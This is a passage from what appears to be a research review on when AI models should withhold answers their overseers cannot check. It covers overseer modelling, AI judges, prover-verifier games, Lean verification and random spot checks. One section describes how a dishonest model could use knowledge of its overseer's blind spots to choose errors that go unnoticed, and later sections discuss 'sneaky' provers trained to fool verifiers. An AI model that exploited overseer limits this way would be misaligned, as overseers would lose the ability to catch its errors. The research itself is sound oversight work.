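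Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, studied how models handle a sentence such as "Anna believes the cup is blue; in reality it is red." They found that models use the same kind of internal storage for both colours, with no label marking one as a belief. A separate mechanism selects the right colour when the model is asked a question. Of the models they tested, those with 7 billion parameters could do this kind of task reliably, but those with 3 billion couldn't.

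A model can still confuse the two beliefs. *Mechanist* (2026) gives the example of a model that knows the 2026 World Cup final is in New Jersey and reads that James believes it is in Los Angeles. The model may then give Los Angeles as the real location, or New Jersey as James's belief.

Both mistakes would undermine the overseer-limit trigger. If the overseer's belief replaces the model's, the model will repeat the overseer's errors. If the model attributes its own knowledge to the overseer, it may predict that the cardiologist will notice the missing patients because the model itself would. It would then set b too low and release an answer it should withhold.

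Zhang (2026), in *The Curse of Knowledge in Role-Playing Language Models*, tested for this kind of leak by having models speak as game characters who couldn't hear or understand a nearby conversation. Zhang estimated how often a model would mention the right details by guessing and subtracted this from the results. Across 11 open models, characters mentioned these details at a rate 67 percentage points above guessing when the conversation was in a language they didn't know, although most models correctly stated what the characters could perceive. Five of six proprietary models rarely leaked information in the main test, but changing the format of the prompt raised the rate in two of the six from near zero to 13 and 21 points.

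A model may therefore describe its overseer's limits correctly and still fail to take them into account. The leak stopped when Zhang gave the models only what the character could observe. A developer could similarly give a fresh copy of the model only the documents the cardiologist has. But the copy would still have more statistical knowledge than the cardiologist, because hiding documents doesn't remove what a model learned in training.

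### Where the information could come from

A model can learn about its overseer from the overseer's past verdicts, but only if somebody later finds out which answers were right. When nearly all the answers are right, a record of acceptances alone can't distinguish a careful overseer from a lenient one. Even if the wrong answers are later identified, 1,000 answers from a model that is right 97% of the time include only about 30 wrong ones from which to estimate b. The overseer's labels in training data may also reveal the overseer's limits, as Yang and colleagues suspect.

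A developer could also describe the overseer to the model, for example as a cardiologist with little statistical training. Kang, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation*, warn that a few traits fit many different people. They recommend giving a model samples of a person's own dialogue. For an overseer, these could be reviews they have written. They also found that models simulate people more accurately before the training that turns them into chat assistants. However, they measured how well models predict what people say in conversation, and a model could do this well without being able to predict which errors a person would miss.

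The most informative way to estimate b is to plant errors in a set of answers and count how many the overseer accepts. If the overseer rejects all 29 planted errors, the calculation used for clean audits gives about 95% confidence that b is below 10% for errors of that kind. The tester doesn't have to be better than the overseer at solving the problems, because the tester knows where the errors are, just as the attacker in ARC's example knows which weakness they exploited.

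Such a test covers only errors the tester can think of. Christiano and colleagues imagine a system that defeats a camera by using a fact about transistors that no human knows. No human tester could plant such an error, so the overseer's score would be a poor guide to whether they would catch one.

### The double use of an overseer model

The estimate of b that should lead a model to abstain could also help a dishonest model choose errors that its overseer won't notice. To get the cardiologist to accept a false conclusion, for example, it would leave out the patients who stopped taking the drug rather than make an obvious arithmetic mistake.

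Training may give a model information about its overseer's limits anyway. A model that learns from people's judgements can earn more reward by predicting what they will approve, including what they will approve by mistake. In Wen and colleagues' flawed experiment, false acceptance rose although no one intended it. If a model already represents its overseer's limits, leaving out the overseer-limit trigger keeps it from using that information to abstain when the overseer can't check its answer, but doesn't keep it from using the information dishonestly.

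This reply is more convincing for a rough map than for a detailed one. Training labels might show that doctors are often poor judges of statistics. A direct test could show that this cardiologist accepted eight of ten analyses with missing patients, which the model might never have learned otherwise. Developers could keep such results in a separate program that decides when to withhold the model's answers, and use them to choose which answers a statistician should audit.

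## How well models judge what others can do

Researchers have mostly tested whether models can predict which exam questions students find hard or whether another AI system will answer correctly, rather than whether they can predict an overseer's verdicts. A model could do well on these tests and still misjudge its overseer. But if it can't tell which questions people find hard, there is little reason to trust its judgment of which answers they could check.

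### Which questions people find hard

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?*, asked 21 language models to rate the difficulty of about 4,200 exam questions whose difficulty was known from real students' results. The questions came from the American medical licensing exam, Cambridge English reading tests and the SAT, an American college admission test. More than 300 medical students had tried each of the 667 medical questions. The models saw each question with its correct answer.

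The researchers compared each model's ranking of the questions with the students' results. A rank correlation of 1 means the two orders are identical, and 0 means they are unrelated. The average was 0.28. If difficulty follows a bell curve, a model with that score would pick the harder of two questions about 59% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing. Newer models weren't reliably better. GPT-5 scored 0.34, while the older GPT-4.1 had the highest score, 0.44. On average, the models did best on SAT maths, at 0.41, and worst on the medical questions, at 0.13.

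The more advanced models also tended to rate questions as easier than students found them, possibly because they rarely fail where students do. Among the third of medical questions that students found hardest, 70% were answered correctly by over 90% of the models. Even the models' actual mistakes were a poor guide to what students found hard. Li and colleagues used the Rasch formula to work out each question's difficulty for the models, and the correlation with its difficulty for students was only 0.13 in medicine and 0.39 in SAT maths.

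Role-play did little to fix this. GPT-5 answered 94.6% of the medical questions correctly in its normal mode and 93.9% when told to act as a weak student. Across models, such prompts usually changed accuracy by less than one percentage point. Averaging the difficulty ratings from several role-play prompts raised GPT-5's correlation to 0.47, but Li and colleagues think this happened because averaging removes noise, not because the model had learned to think like a student. Their prompts described weak students only briefly and included no examples of students' mistakes, so more detail or some examples might have helped.

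The study doesn't directly address abstention. The students had to find answers, while an overseer has to check them, and a difficulty rating for a whole group doesn't show what one person could do in 20 minutes. The models also didn't have to predict which wrong answers would fool people. But if a model overestimates its overseer as these models overestimated students, it will release answers it should withhold.

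### Predicting mistakes from the outside

A model has access to its own internal states when it estimates whether it is right, but not to a human overseer's. If good predictions depended on such access, a model would always judge its overseer much less accurately than it judges itself.

In *Generalized Correctness Models*, Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2026) found little sign that a model has an advantage in judging its own answers. They trained two models of similar size, Llama3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B, to predict whether each of them would answer questions from a broad multiple-choice test correctly. When the predictor could see the answers, Qwen judged both models' answers better than Llama did, probably because it knew more of the correct ones. When the predictor saw only the questions, the two were about equally good at predicting either model. Llama predicted its own correctness with 77.6%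 accuracy, and Qwen predicted Llama's with 78.2%. These two scores are weak evidence on their own, because Llama gets about 78% of the questions right, so always predicting success would have worked as well.

The results with past records are more convincing. Xiao and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on the marked answers of eight different models. It predicted which of Llama3-70B's answers were right with an AUROC of 0.85, compared with 0.58 for Llama's own confidence. Llama had no special training for this, so the comparison favours the smaller model. In a fairer comparison, the same Qwen model predicted its own mistakes better after training on all eight models' records (0.87) than after training only on its own (0.84).

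The predictor also worked on models whose records it had never seen. On a new set of questions, it still ranked answers well, but its probabilities were off by about 10 percentage points on average, compared with about 2 for a predictor trained on those questions. Adjusting the probabilities using graded answers to 5% of the new questions reduced the error to about 3 points.

A smaller study, *Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues, 2026), found a limited exception. It trained probes to predict whether a model would answer a question correctly. Some probes read that model's own activations on the question, and others read a different model's activations on the same question. The study used three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters and five sets of questions. On the full sets, a probe on another model usually did as well as a probe on the model itself.

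This could happen simply because the models tended to succeed and fail on the same questions. Any two models had the same result on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of maths problems. Ashuach and colleagues therefore looked at questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. On the factual ones, probes on the model itself had an advantage of about 5% in all nine combinations of model and dataset, but in maths they had none. A plausible reason is that models differ in which facts they remember, while any model that reads a calculation can detect how difficult it is.

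A model can learn a lot about another agent's mistakes from a record of that agent's marked answers. Seeing inside the agent would help only a little more, and only on some factual questions. The main handicap is the lack of such records. Both studies used thousands of marked answers, and few human overseers have a comparable history of verdicts.

The high rate of agreement also makes it easy to overrate how well a model judges its overseer's abilities. A model might just predict that whatever is hard for the model is also hard for the overseer. That prediction could often be correct on a random set of questions, but it would fail on questions that are easy for the model and hard for the overseer, which are the ones the overseer-limit trigger is meant for.

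### Which rules a program can check

An overseer may also be a program, such as one that checks an AI agent's actions against a bank's rules. It can check requirements that a fixed procedure can settle but not those that need judgement, and a single rule often contains both. For example, if a firm must disclose material conflicts of interest within three business days, a program can compare the dates but can't determine whether a conflict is material.

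*Not Self-Decidable* (Rhodes, 2026) tested whether models can find this boundary. Claude Sonnet, Claude Opus, GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-70B each sorted 832 conditions into those a fixed check could settle and those that needed a judge. Rhodes measured their agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the amount expected by chance. Kappa was between 0.92 and 0.99 on clear cases, but between 0.20 and 0.50 on 231 conditions taken from the EU AI Act and from guidance by FINRA, which regulates American brokers. GPT-4o classified 41 of these 231 conditions as ones a fixed check could settle, while Llama classified 145 that way.

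On 73 conditions from the rules of a working credit agent, the models tended to make the same mistake, so disagreement between them would not always warn a developer that something was wrong. Of the 24 conditions that needed judgement, GPT-4o labelled 17 as checkable by a program, Sonnet 15, Llama 11 and Opus 7. All four models were wrong on the same seven conditions. One rule forbids the agent to record a customer's consent as logged unless the customer has explicitly agreed. Checking this looks like a simple lookup, but the agent fills in that field itself, so a program that reads it would only repeat the agent's own account.

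The 24 conditions are a small sample from one agent, and the percentages have margins of error spanning about 35 points. The labels are also open to question. The labels for the agent's rules are based on how its developers graded compliance, and Rhodes counted as needing judgement 20 rules that were graded by both a program and a judge. Counting them the other way leaves only four conditions that need judgement, though GPT-4o still overestimates the program most and Opus least. Another language model labelled the regulatory text.

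A person then sorted 53 whole FINRA rules without seeing the models' labels. Agreement between models was again low, with kappa between 0.34 and 0.48, but this time every model leaned towards caution. They sent a judge 45–85% of the rules that a program could have settled, and wrongly assigned only 3–18% of the others to a program. The finding of low agreement therefore seems more reliable than any claim about which way models err.

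Longer instructions with worked examples made the models agree on 71 more regulatory conditions, but the agreed label was right only 58% of the time, compared with 89% where the models had agreed without this help. The instructions didn't reduce disagreement on the agent's rules.

The overseer in these experiments is a known procedure, unaffected by the moods, deadlines and gaps in education that can affect a human overseer, yet the models still often misjudged what it could do. However, the study covered only whether a suitable check could exist, not how often an existing checker accepts wrong answers.

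### Keeping track of what others know

Experiments on whether models understand what other people know seem to conflict. In *Are LLMs Smarter Than Chimpanzees?*, Yang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested models on 500 short stories. In one, Mark throws a stick for his dog, which finds an injured person in the bushes, out of Mark's sight. The model has to predict whether Mark will look for his dog or call an ambulance. The correct answer is that he will look for his dog, because he doesn't know about the injured person.

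People chose correctly 92% of the time, although only two people took the test, on 50 questions each. Guessing gives 50%. GPT-4o scored 49%, GPT-5.4 61%, and Claude-4.5-Opus, the best model, 69%. Longer reasoning made no clear difference.

By contrast, Nutchanon Yongsatianchot reports almost perfect results for GPT-5 in the workshop volume *ToM4AI 2026* (Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2026). In the experiment, Alice puts her violin in a blue container and leaves. Her sister moves it to another of the four containers and rearranges them all. The model must estimate how likely Alice is to look first in each one. GPT-5 gave the blue container a probability of about 100%, whether or not the prompt revealed where the violin was. GPT-4o-mini gave it only 12–35%, apparently because it considered where the violin might be instead of where Alice thought it was.

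The two tasks differ in how obviously they test what a character knows. Asking where Alice will look for a violin that somebody has moved is a familiar test of false beliefs, and GPT-5.4 also does well on an older set of short stories about where objects are, scoring 90%. Nothing in Mark's story points to the gap in his knowledge. When Yang, Zhao and colleagues told the models to pay attention to what the character knew, scores rose by 14.8 percentage points on average, and the best reached 85%. Models of this generation could often work out what somebody didn't know, but sometimes only when reminded to. A developer who wants a model to consider its overseer's limits should therefore explicitly ask it to estimate them.

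GPT-5 also overestimated how well people would do on the violin test. Adults who took it in 2007 gave the blue container a probability of only 59–71%, because knowing where an object is makes it harder to reason as if you didn't. When Yongsatianchot asked GPT-5 to predict people's answers, it gave 80–85%, even though it mentioned this bias in 15–21% of its reasoning. A model with the same tendency would overestimate its overseer's ability to catch errors.

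Both tasks concern what a person has seen, but an overseer has usually seen the whole answer and may still be unable to work out that it is wrong. For example, a cardiologist reviewing a drug trial may read every line of the analysis without realising that the missing patients matter.

### Records and direct tests

Models are poor at guessing what others can do, so developers may do better to measure it. Kim and Moon (2026), in *Do Vision-Language Models Know Their Own Visual Weaknesses?*, compared the two approaches for models that read images as well as text. They asked each model how accurate it would be at tasks such as counting objects or reading charts, and then tested it. When predicting which of two kinds of task they would do worse on, the 26 open models they analysed were right only 52% of the time. A prediction based on other models' average accuracy on the same tasks was right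 94% of the time.

Fairly recent proprietary models had trouble too. GPT-6.1 Terra predicted an overall accuracy of 86%, close to its actual 87%. But it predicted its lowest accuracy for finding details in high-resolution images, which was one of its best tasks, at 94%.

Showing the open models 15 of their own past answers to each kind of question, marked right or wrong, cut the average error in their predictions from 22 to 12 percentage points. Showing the same answers without marks cut it only to 19. The models mostly repeated the success rate in the marked answers, so a developer could have done about as well by counting the correct ones. The study concerns models' predictions about themselves, but an overseer's marked verdicts should be useful in the same way.

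A model may still misuse a record. In one experiment in *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (2025), models could answer a question or pass it to a teammate whose past results they had seen. Claude Opus 4.1 said in one explanation of its choice that it had got 32 out of 50 questions right, and in another that it had got 32 wrong. Grok 3 passed a question to its teammate although it had a likely answer, saying it wanted to learn more about the teammate. These individual examples don't show how often such things happen, but they are a reason to let ordinary software do the counting.

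A developer can also test an overseer directly. *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors* (Gozel, 2026) studied AI judges that score programs. In one task, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote 96 programs to merge overlapping ranges of numbers. It wrote them in batches, and software used the highest-scoring programs as the basis for the next batch. Each score combined the results of a few visible tests with a judge's verdict. Separate hidden tests showed which programs worked.

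With Claude Opus 4.8 as the judge, 90 of the 96 programs got high scores despite failing the hidden tests, and 93 did when Gozel repeated the experiment. Many wrongly joined ranges that don't touch, such as 1–2 and 3–4. Opus noticed the line responsible and gave it as a reason for a perfect score. With the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 as the judge, only four programs got high scores despite failing the hidden tests.

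Gozel could have anticipated this by asking each judge to write the program itself. In three attempts each, Opus succeeded once and Haiku every time, the opposite of what their prices and general ability would have suggested. Testing each judge on four tasks took 12 requests and cost about 15 pence for Opus and 3 pence for Haiku.

The same test helped explain when a popular safeguard fails. In this safeguard, the judge writes its own solution before seeing any candidates, then accepts only those that match. On the task of merging ranges, this reduced the number of bad programs with high scores to zero. On another task, reading lengths of time from text, neither judge had found a correct solution in any of its three attempts. Opus's own solution was wrong, and the number of bad programs accepted rose from 37 to 50 in one run and from 41 to 75 in the other.

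The judges could realistically have gone wrong on only two of the four tasks, so this is a small demonstration. Three attempts also give only a very rough estimate. Opus solved the range problem just once in the test but had a correct solution when it needed one, which may have been partly luck. The method is most useful for overseers who check answers by solving the problem themselves. It would underrate someone who can check an answer but couldn't have produced it, such as a ten-year-old checking a finished sudoku.

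Other results support measuring an overseer's ability instead of guessing it. *ReplayRCA* (2026) tested five AI supervisors on 87 recorded runs of AI agents and scored them by how much damage they would have prevented. Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a small open-weights model, scored highest, with no reliable difference between them. Both wrote several times as much reasoning at each checkpoint as GPT-6.1 Sol. A model that judged these supervisors by size or reputation would have ranked them badly.

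A test must also measure the right thing. Rhodes first tried to find out which rules a program could settle by writing a program for each rule and comparing its verdicts with an AI judge's. Programs that agreed with the judge on some cases usually agreed with it on others. But this agreement was almost no evidence of whether a program could really settle the rule, because the judge overlooked the same things as the models that had sorted the rules.

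Rhodes then ran the programs on 36 invented records of an agent's actions. A rule passed only if its program used information the agent couldn't write, responded to changes in that information, and gave the same verdict when the record was reworded. This test rejected five of the seven conditions on which all four models had been wrong. But it accepted only 20 conditions, three of them wrongly, while the models' unanimous vote had accepted 41, seven of them wrongly, so the share of mistakes was almost the same.

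### Changing only the overseer

None of these studies directly tests whether a model distinguishes its own doubt from its overseer's limits. An experiment could test this by changing the overseer while keeping the question and answer fixed. If the model is 90% sure that a drug prevents heart attacks, it should stay 90% sure when a cardiologist replaces a statistician as the reader of its analysis, but its estimate of whether the reader would catch a mistake should change.

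The test could work like this:

1. The experimenters collect answers the model has written to questions whose correct answers they know but keep from the model and the overseers. They include plenty of wrong answers, planting some if necessary.
2. Several overseers check the same answers. Each works with a set amount of time and a set of tools, and the experimenters record every verdict.
3. For each answer, a fresh copy of the model states the probability that the answer is right. It then reads a description of one overseer, estimates how likely that overseer is to accept the answer if it is right and if it is wrong, restates its own confidence, and decides whether to release the answer.
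4. The experimenters repeat the third step with each of the other overseers and compare the results.

The wording of the answer must stay the same for every overseer. If a model could rewrite its answer for each one, the experimenters wouldn't know whether a change in verdicts came from the overseer or from the presentation. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) gave AI overseers work to review, along with records of how it was done that varied in detail. The overseers caught at least 99% of the errors at every level of detail, but with the most detailed records they rejected 21 percentage points more of the correct work.

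Experimenters should also tell the model that they assigned overseers at random. Otherwise it might reasonably treat a professor as evidence that the question is hard, and lower its confidence in its answer. A useful control is to change an irrelevant detail, such as the overseer's name, which should not change any of the model's estimates.

The following table uses invented numbers to show how two models might behave. Each model has written 100 analyses of drug trials, and the same three overseers check them.

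| Model | Overseer | Withheld because the model is unsure | Withheld because of the overseer's limits | Predicted false acceptance rate | Actual false acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separates the triggers | Statistician with a week and the raw data | 12 | 5 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| Separates the triggers | Statistician with 20 minutes and a summary | 12 | 25 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| Separates the triggers | Cardiologist with 20 minutes and a summary | 12 | 45 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
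| Merely cautious | Statistician with a week and the raw data | 12 | 25 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Merely cautious | Statistician with 20 minutes and a summary | 12 | 25 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Merely cautious | Cardiologist with 20 minutes and a summary | 12 | 25 | 0.50 | 0.85 |

A test with only the hurried statistician would not distinguish the two models, because both withhold 37 answers and give the same reasons. Changing the overseer shows that the cautious model's decisions don't depend on who is checking, even though it mentions the overseer's limits 25% of the time. It withholds too much from the careful statistician and too little from the cardiologist.

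A model could also fail by letting the overseer affect its own confidence. Suppose it withheld 12 answers as too uncertain when the cardiologist was checking but 30 when the careful statistician was. It might be less willing to answer when the overseer could catch a mistake, which is roughly the opposite of what the overseer-limit trigger requires.

A model could move in the right direction just by learning to release more answers whenever it reads the word "expert", so the experimenters have to compare its estimates with the overseers' actual mistakes. In the table, the model that separates the triggers mispredicts false acceptance rates by 0.05 on average, and the cautious model by 0.25.

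A model's predictions could be accurate on average because it knows how lenient each overseer is in general, even if it doesn't know which mistakes they miss. Among wrong answers, the model should give a higher chance of acceptance to those that fooled the overseer than to those the overseer caught. AUROC can measure whether it does. The model should also predict better than a simple count of the overseer's past verdicts. Kim and Moon made a similar comparison between models' predictions and the average results of other models. The most informative questions are those that the model finds easy and the overseer finds hard, because a model that only assumes the overseer shares its own doubts will fail on them.

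Such a test takes a lot of work with human overseers. Measuring a false acceptance rate near 0.5 to within about 10 percentage points requires roughly 100 wrong answers. At 20 minutes each, one overseer would need more than 33 hours to check the wrong answers alone. AI overseers would be much cheaper, which would allow a larger test, but they may miss different errors than people do.

The experimenters also have to know the correct answers, so they can't include questions that no one can answer. They can imitate this situation by choosing overseers who know much less than they do. Predicting a student's mistakes is a meaningful test, but a model that passes it might still fail to predict the mistakes of the five physicists who read the Yang–Mills proof.

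## What should follow each kind of abstention

The most useful next step after a model abstains depends on why it abstained. An unsure model lacks evidence, so it should say how unsure it is and why, then look for the evidence or pass the question to someone more likely to know. A model that is sure of an answer its overseer can't check should say that it is confident, that the overseer can't confirm the answer, and what would make a check possible.

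Confusing these responses wastes effort. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses 5, and abstaining scores zero. Suppose also that a literature search would show the model whether its answer is right. A model that is 60% sure should abstain if it can't search. If it can, it will answer only when the search confirms its answer, so the search raises its average score from zero to 0.6. A model that is 97% sure would average 0.82 points without the search and 0.97 with it, a gain of only 0.15. The search also doesn't help the overseer check the answer.

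An unsure model might send this message to the cardiologist who asked about the drug trial:

> I don't know whether this drug prevents heart attacks. I'd put the chance at about 60%, because one patient in seven stopped taking it and the report leaves out their results. The trial's registry entry may include them, so I can look there next. If it doesn't, the statistician who ran the trial should know.

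If the model is sure, but the cardiologist has only 20 minutes and a printed summary, the message should be different:

> I've analysed whether this drug prevents heart attacks, and I'm about 97% confident in the result. I'd ask you not to act on it yet, because you couldn't confirm it from the summary. The result depends on how I handled the data from patients who stopped taking the drug. A statistician with the patient records could test that step in a day. I've attached my code and a list of those patients.

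If the model abstains because it is unsure, the case should go to someone who may know what happened to the missing patients. If the model is sure but its overseer can't check the answer, the case should go to someone who can test how the model handled those patients, even if that person knows nothing about heart disease.

A model that is sure shouldn't pretend to be unsure to seem modest. If it reports 60% confidence, the cardiologist may spend time on another literature search. The developer will also find that many answers reported at 60% confidence are right 97% of the time, which makes the model's reported confidence less useful on questions where it has real doubts.

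The second message leaves out the conclusion. Including it would help the statistician, but a busy cardiologist might act on it despite the warning. If a mistake would do serious harm, the model can send the conclusion only to the person who will check it.

When the model is uncertain and its overseer can't check the answer, the model should usually deal with its own doubt first, since there is little point in preparing a check for an answer it may abandon. Formal proof is an exception because it can settle both the model's doubt and the overseer's at once.

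### Proofs that a computer can check

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics manuscripts by an unreleased model, reporting progress on 372 problems. It withdrew three within a day, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). A sign error had invalidated a central argument in one manuscript and a construction used in the other two. OpenAI revised 14 other manuscripts, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026).

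About 45% of the manuscripts came with Lean code. None of the three withdrawn manuscripts did, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean.

OpenAI flagged the uncheckable answers instead of withholding them, warning that results without a Lean version might contain errors. Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell University, told Retraction Watch that the company should have announced the Lean-verified manuscripts first. His proposal resembles the overseer-limit trigger applied to a whole batch. It would have delayed about 400 manuscripts, three of which proved faulty within a day. Nobody knows how many of the others contain mistakes, and finding out will be slow. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 of the manuscripts in his field, number theory, and told New Scientist that mathematicians would need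 time to accept the work.

As with Navier–Stokes, somebody also has to confirm that the Lean code states the right theorem. Xena illustrates this with a two-line attempt to state Fermat's Last Theorem. The code states that no natural numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. Lean accepts this as a well-formed statement, but it is false, because Lean counts zero as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

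This mistake would come to light when someone tried to prove the statement, since Lean wouldn't accept a proof of something false. A statement that is true but too weak is more dangerous. If the code adds an assumption, covers only some cases or leaves out half the theorem, the proof may pass without establishing what the paper claims.

Something similar happened with the OpenAI manuscripts. For about 38 of the 290 theorems that came with code (13%), the code didn't state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI had never claimed that it did. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but the main result in its Lean code is a corollary from the paper. A reader who assumed that the Lean code confirmed the paper's main theorem would have accepted a result nobody had checked.

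A Lean expert can usually tell quickly whether a short statement is right, but some statements are long. The company Axiom produced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of symmetry. The file with the statement draws on more than 250,000 lines of AI-generated code, of which about 5,600 contain the definitions that determine what the theorem means. The Xena post's author had met nobody who claimed to have checked all of these definitions carefully. The strongest evidence that they are right is that the proof works, because a wrong definition would probably have made the theorem false. A formal proof therefore reduces how much a person has to check, in this case to a few thousand lines, but doesn't eliminate the need to check.

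The overseer also has to be able to run the check. When Anthropic produced 13 million lines of Lean proving Fermat's Last Theorem, a writer who tried to compile them ran out of memory. He told the company he couldn't make any claims about the proof until he saw the code compile, and Anthropic gave him access to a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. Lean has also had a bug that could have let it accept an invalid proof. Programmers have written its core in several languages, as Hindustan Times notes, so one version can catch another's mistakes.

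Formal proofs have become much easier to produce. In *A Beginner’s Guide on How to Autoformalize Mathematics in Lean* (November 2026), Liehr, Muñoz-Lahoz and Taylor offer a basic set of prompts for translating any self-contained paper of less than 150 pages into Lean. They advise mathematicians to learn to read Lean statements even if a model writes the code. When a model is confident in a proof that its overseer can't check, translating the proof into Lean is now often the obvious next step.

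Outside mathematics, formal proof covers less of the problem. Lean could confirm that the drug trial's statistics follow from the patient records, but not that the records are accurate or that leaving out certain patients was reasonable.

### Training a model to write checkable answers

Where no formal checker exists, developers can train a model to write answers that a weaker checker can judge. In a prover-verifier game, a strong model (the prover) learns to write convincing solutions, and a smaller model (the verifier) learns to tell right solutions from wrong ones. The prover sometimes plays a "sneaky" role, in which it earns reward by getting the verifier to accept a wrong answer. Training alternates between the two models, so the verifier becomes harder to fool. Ideally, it ends up accepting every right answer the prover gives and rejecting every wrong one, however persuasive.

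This training can make the model less accurate. Kirchner and colleagues (2024) reported about 60% accuracy on grade-school maths after a prover-verifier game, compared with 80% for a model trained only to be right. They called the difference a legibility tax. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, attribute it to making one model both find the answer and explain it in a checkable way. They instead train a solver only for accuracy and have a translator rewrite its solution for the checker without changing the answer.

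| Model | Accuracy on grade-school maths |
|---|---|
| Before training | 9.6% |
| Solver alone | 57.0% |
| Solver with translator | 56.9% |
| Prover trained in an ordinary game | 22.3% |

The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time, so the system lost almost no accuracy. The comparison with the ordinary game may make the system look better than it is, because Kim and Lee did not let the ordinary prover reason before writing its proof. They suggest this could be another cause of the low score.

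Training for checkability can still be worthwhile when it lowers accuracy. Suppose a model is right 80% of the time and the overseer, as in the earlier examples, accepts 90% of right answers and 85% of wrong ones. If a wrong answer loses 5 points, releasing an answer is worth −0.13 points on average. If training for checkability lowers accuracy to 60% but also lowers the false acceptance rate to 10%, releasing an answer is worth +0.34, so the less accurate model is more useful. A translator that achieved the same false acceptance rate without losing accuracy would raise this to +0.62.

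Nobody has shown that a translator can do that for human overseers. Kim and Lee used an old 7-billion-parameter Llama model as both solver and translator, with a 1.5-billion-parameter checker. The translated solutions became shorter and more structured, but no people tried to check them. Zhang and colleagues report that training in Kirchner and colleagues' ordinary game did make solutions easier for people to check under time pressure.

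The translator also has to argue for the solver's answer when that answer is wrong, so catching the error depends on the checker. The checker learned from problems with known answers, and the sneaky translator received the right answer so that it could avoid it. Developers would have to hope that the checker's skill carries over to questions nobody can answer, and the same problem applies to the solver's confidence.

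### A few small checks

A reviewer can sometimes test a claim without reading the whole argument for it. Zhang and colleagues propose a protocol in which the model commits to a claim before the reviewer chooses small checks, at least some at random. The model supplies the details the reviewer needs for each check. The reviewer accepts the claim after enough passes, and rejects it if any check fails or time runs out first.

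One of their examples uses a classic test of multiplication with matrices, which are grids of numbers. Suppose a model claims that multiplying matrix A by matrix B gives matrix C. If each has 1,000 rows and columns, redoing the calculation by the standard method takes a billion multiplications. A reviewer can check it much more cheaply:

1. Toss a coin for each column of C and add up the columns that come up heads.
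2. Add up the same columns of B, and multiply A by the result.
3. Compare the two lists of numbers, which must match if C is right.

This takes about a million multiplications. If C has a mistake in only one column, the check catches it when the coin selects that column, which happens half the time. Mistakes in several columns can cancel out, but the chance of catching an error is still at least half. The model can't tailor its mistakes to evade the check, because it can't predict the coin flips.

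More checks catch more errors but also give the reviewer more chances to reject a right answer by mistake. A wrong answer that survives each check half the time will survive five checks about 3% of the time. A reviewer who carries out each check correctly 99% of the time will get all five right about 95% of the time. The table applies the earlier release rule to this trade-off, with a 0.6 chance that the answer is right and a penalty of 5. The figures are for the worst case, where every reviewer mistake makes a right answer fail that check and a wrong one pass it.

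| Number of checks | Right answers accepted (a) | Wrong answers accepted (b) | Value of release |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 50.5% | −0.42 |
| 3 | 97% | 12.9% | +0.32 |
| 5 | 95% | 3.3% | +0.50 |
| 8 | 92% | 0.4% | +0.55 |
| 20 | 82% | almost 0% | +0.49 |

The value peaks at about eight checks, or fewer if the reviewer's time is expensive.

Zhang and colleagues compare five small checks with one complete recalculation by the same reviewer. They want to accept at most 5% of wrong answers and at least 90% of right ones. The five checks meet both targets, accepting at most 3.3% of wrong answers and at least 91% of right ones. The 91% figure is below 95% because they also allow for the model failing to supply adequate details 1% of the time. The complete recalculation accepts up to 6.2% of wrong answers, which is above the 5% target. It would catch every error if done perfectly, but they assume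 the reviewer gets such a laborious task wrong 6% of the time.

The result depends on that assumption. If the recalculation is half as demanding as they assume, it also meets both targets and accepts more right answers than the five checks do. They haven't measured how reliably people perform either task.

Small checks work well for matrices because any error has a good chance of showing up in a random test. Many other errors affect only one part of the work. For the conference schedule with one conflict among 100 requirements, a reviewer who gets one check in ten wrong would need more than 300 checks to meet the 5% limit, even if each were chosen at random, so going through the whole list would be quicker. The drug trial has the same problem, since a reviewer could check ninety-nine sound steps and still miss the one that removed the patients.

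Reviewers may prefer to follow their suspicions, which could help if they know what to look for, but nobody knows how likely a suspicion is to expose an error, and a clever model might steer it. Zhang and colleagues therefore let reviewers mix their own questions with random checks, and base the guarantee only on the random checks. If each round has a 50% chance of being a random matrix check, a wrong answer could survive a round 75% of the time. The reviewer would then need 11 rounds instead of five to bring the chance of a wrong answer surviving them all below 5%.

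Breaking an argument into pieces can also make it harder to judge. Zhang and colleagues recount that in 2020 Saunders and colleagues had people each judge a single step of an argument. The judges caught some bad arguments, but their judgements of individual steps varied widely and the combined verdict was unreliable.

### Specialists and other models as checkers

Some questions need more expertise than any one person has, but specialists can rule out answers in their own fields. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* shows how to measure a model's accuracy from this partial knowledge, if each question has a fixed list of possible answers and there is a specialist for each answer.

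For each question, the developer picks one specialist at random and asks whether the answer is the one in that specialist's field. Suppose there are four options and the specialist rules one out. A right answer never matches the option ruled out. A wrong answer matches it a third of the time, because the specialist was equally likely to rule out any of the three wrong options. The model's error rate on these questions is therefore about three times the share of its answers that match. If 10% match, about 30% are wrong and the model's accuracy is about 70%. In general, with K options and a share q of answers that avoid the one ruled out,

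accuracy = (K − 1)q − (K − 2)

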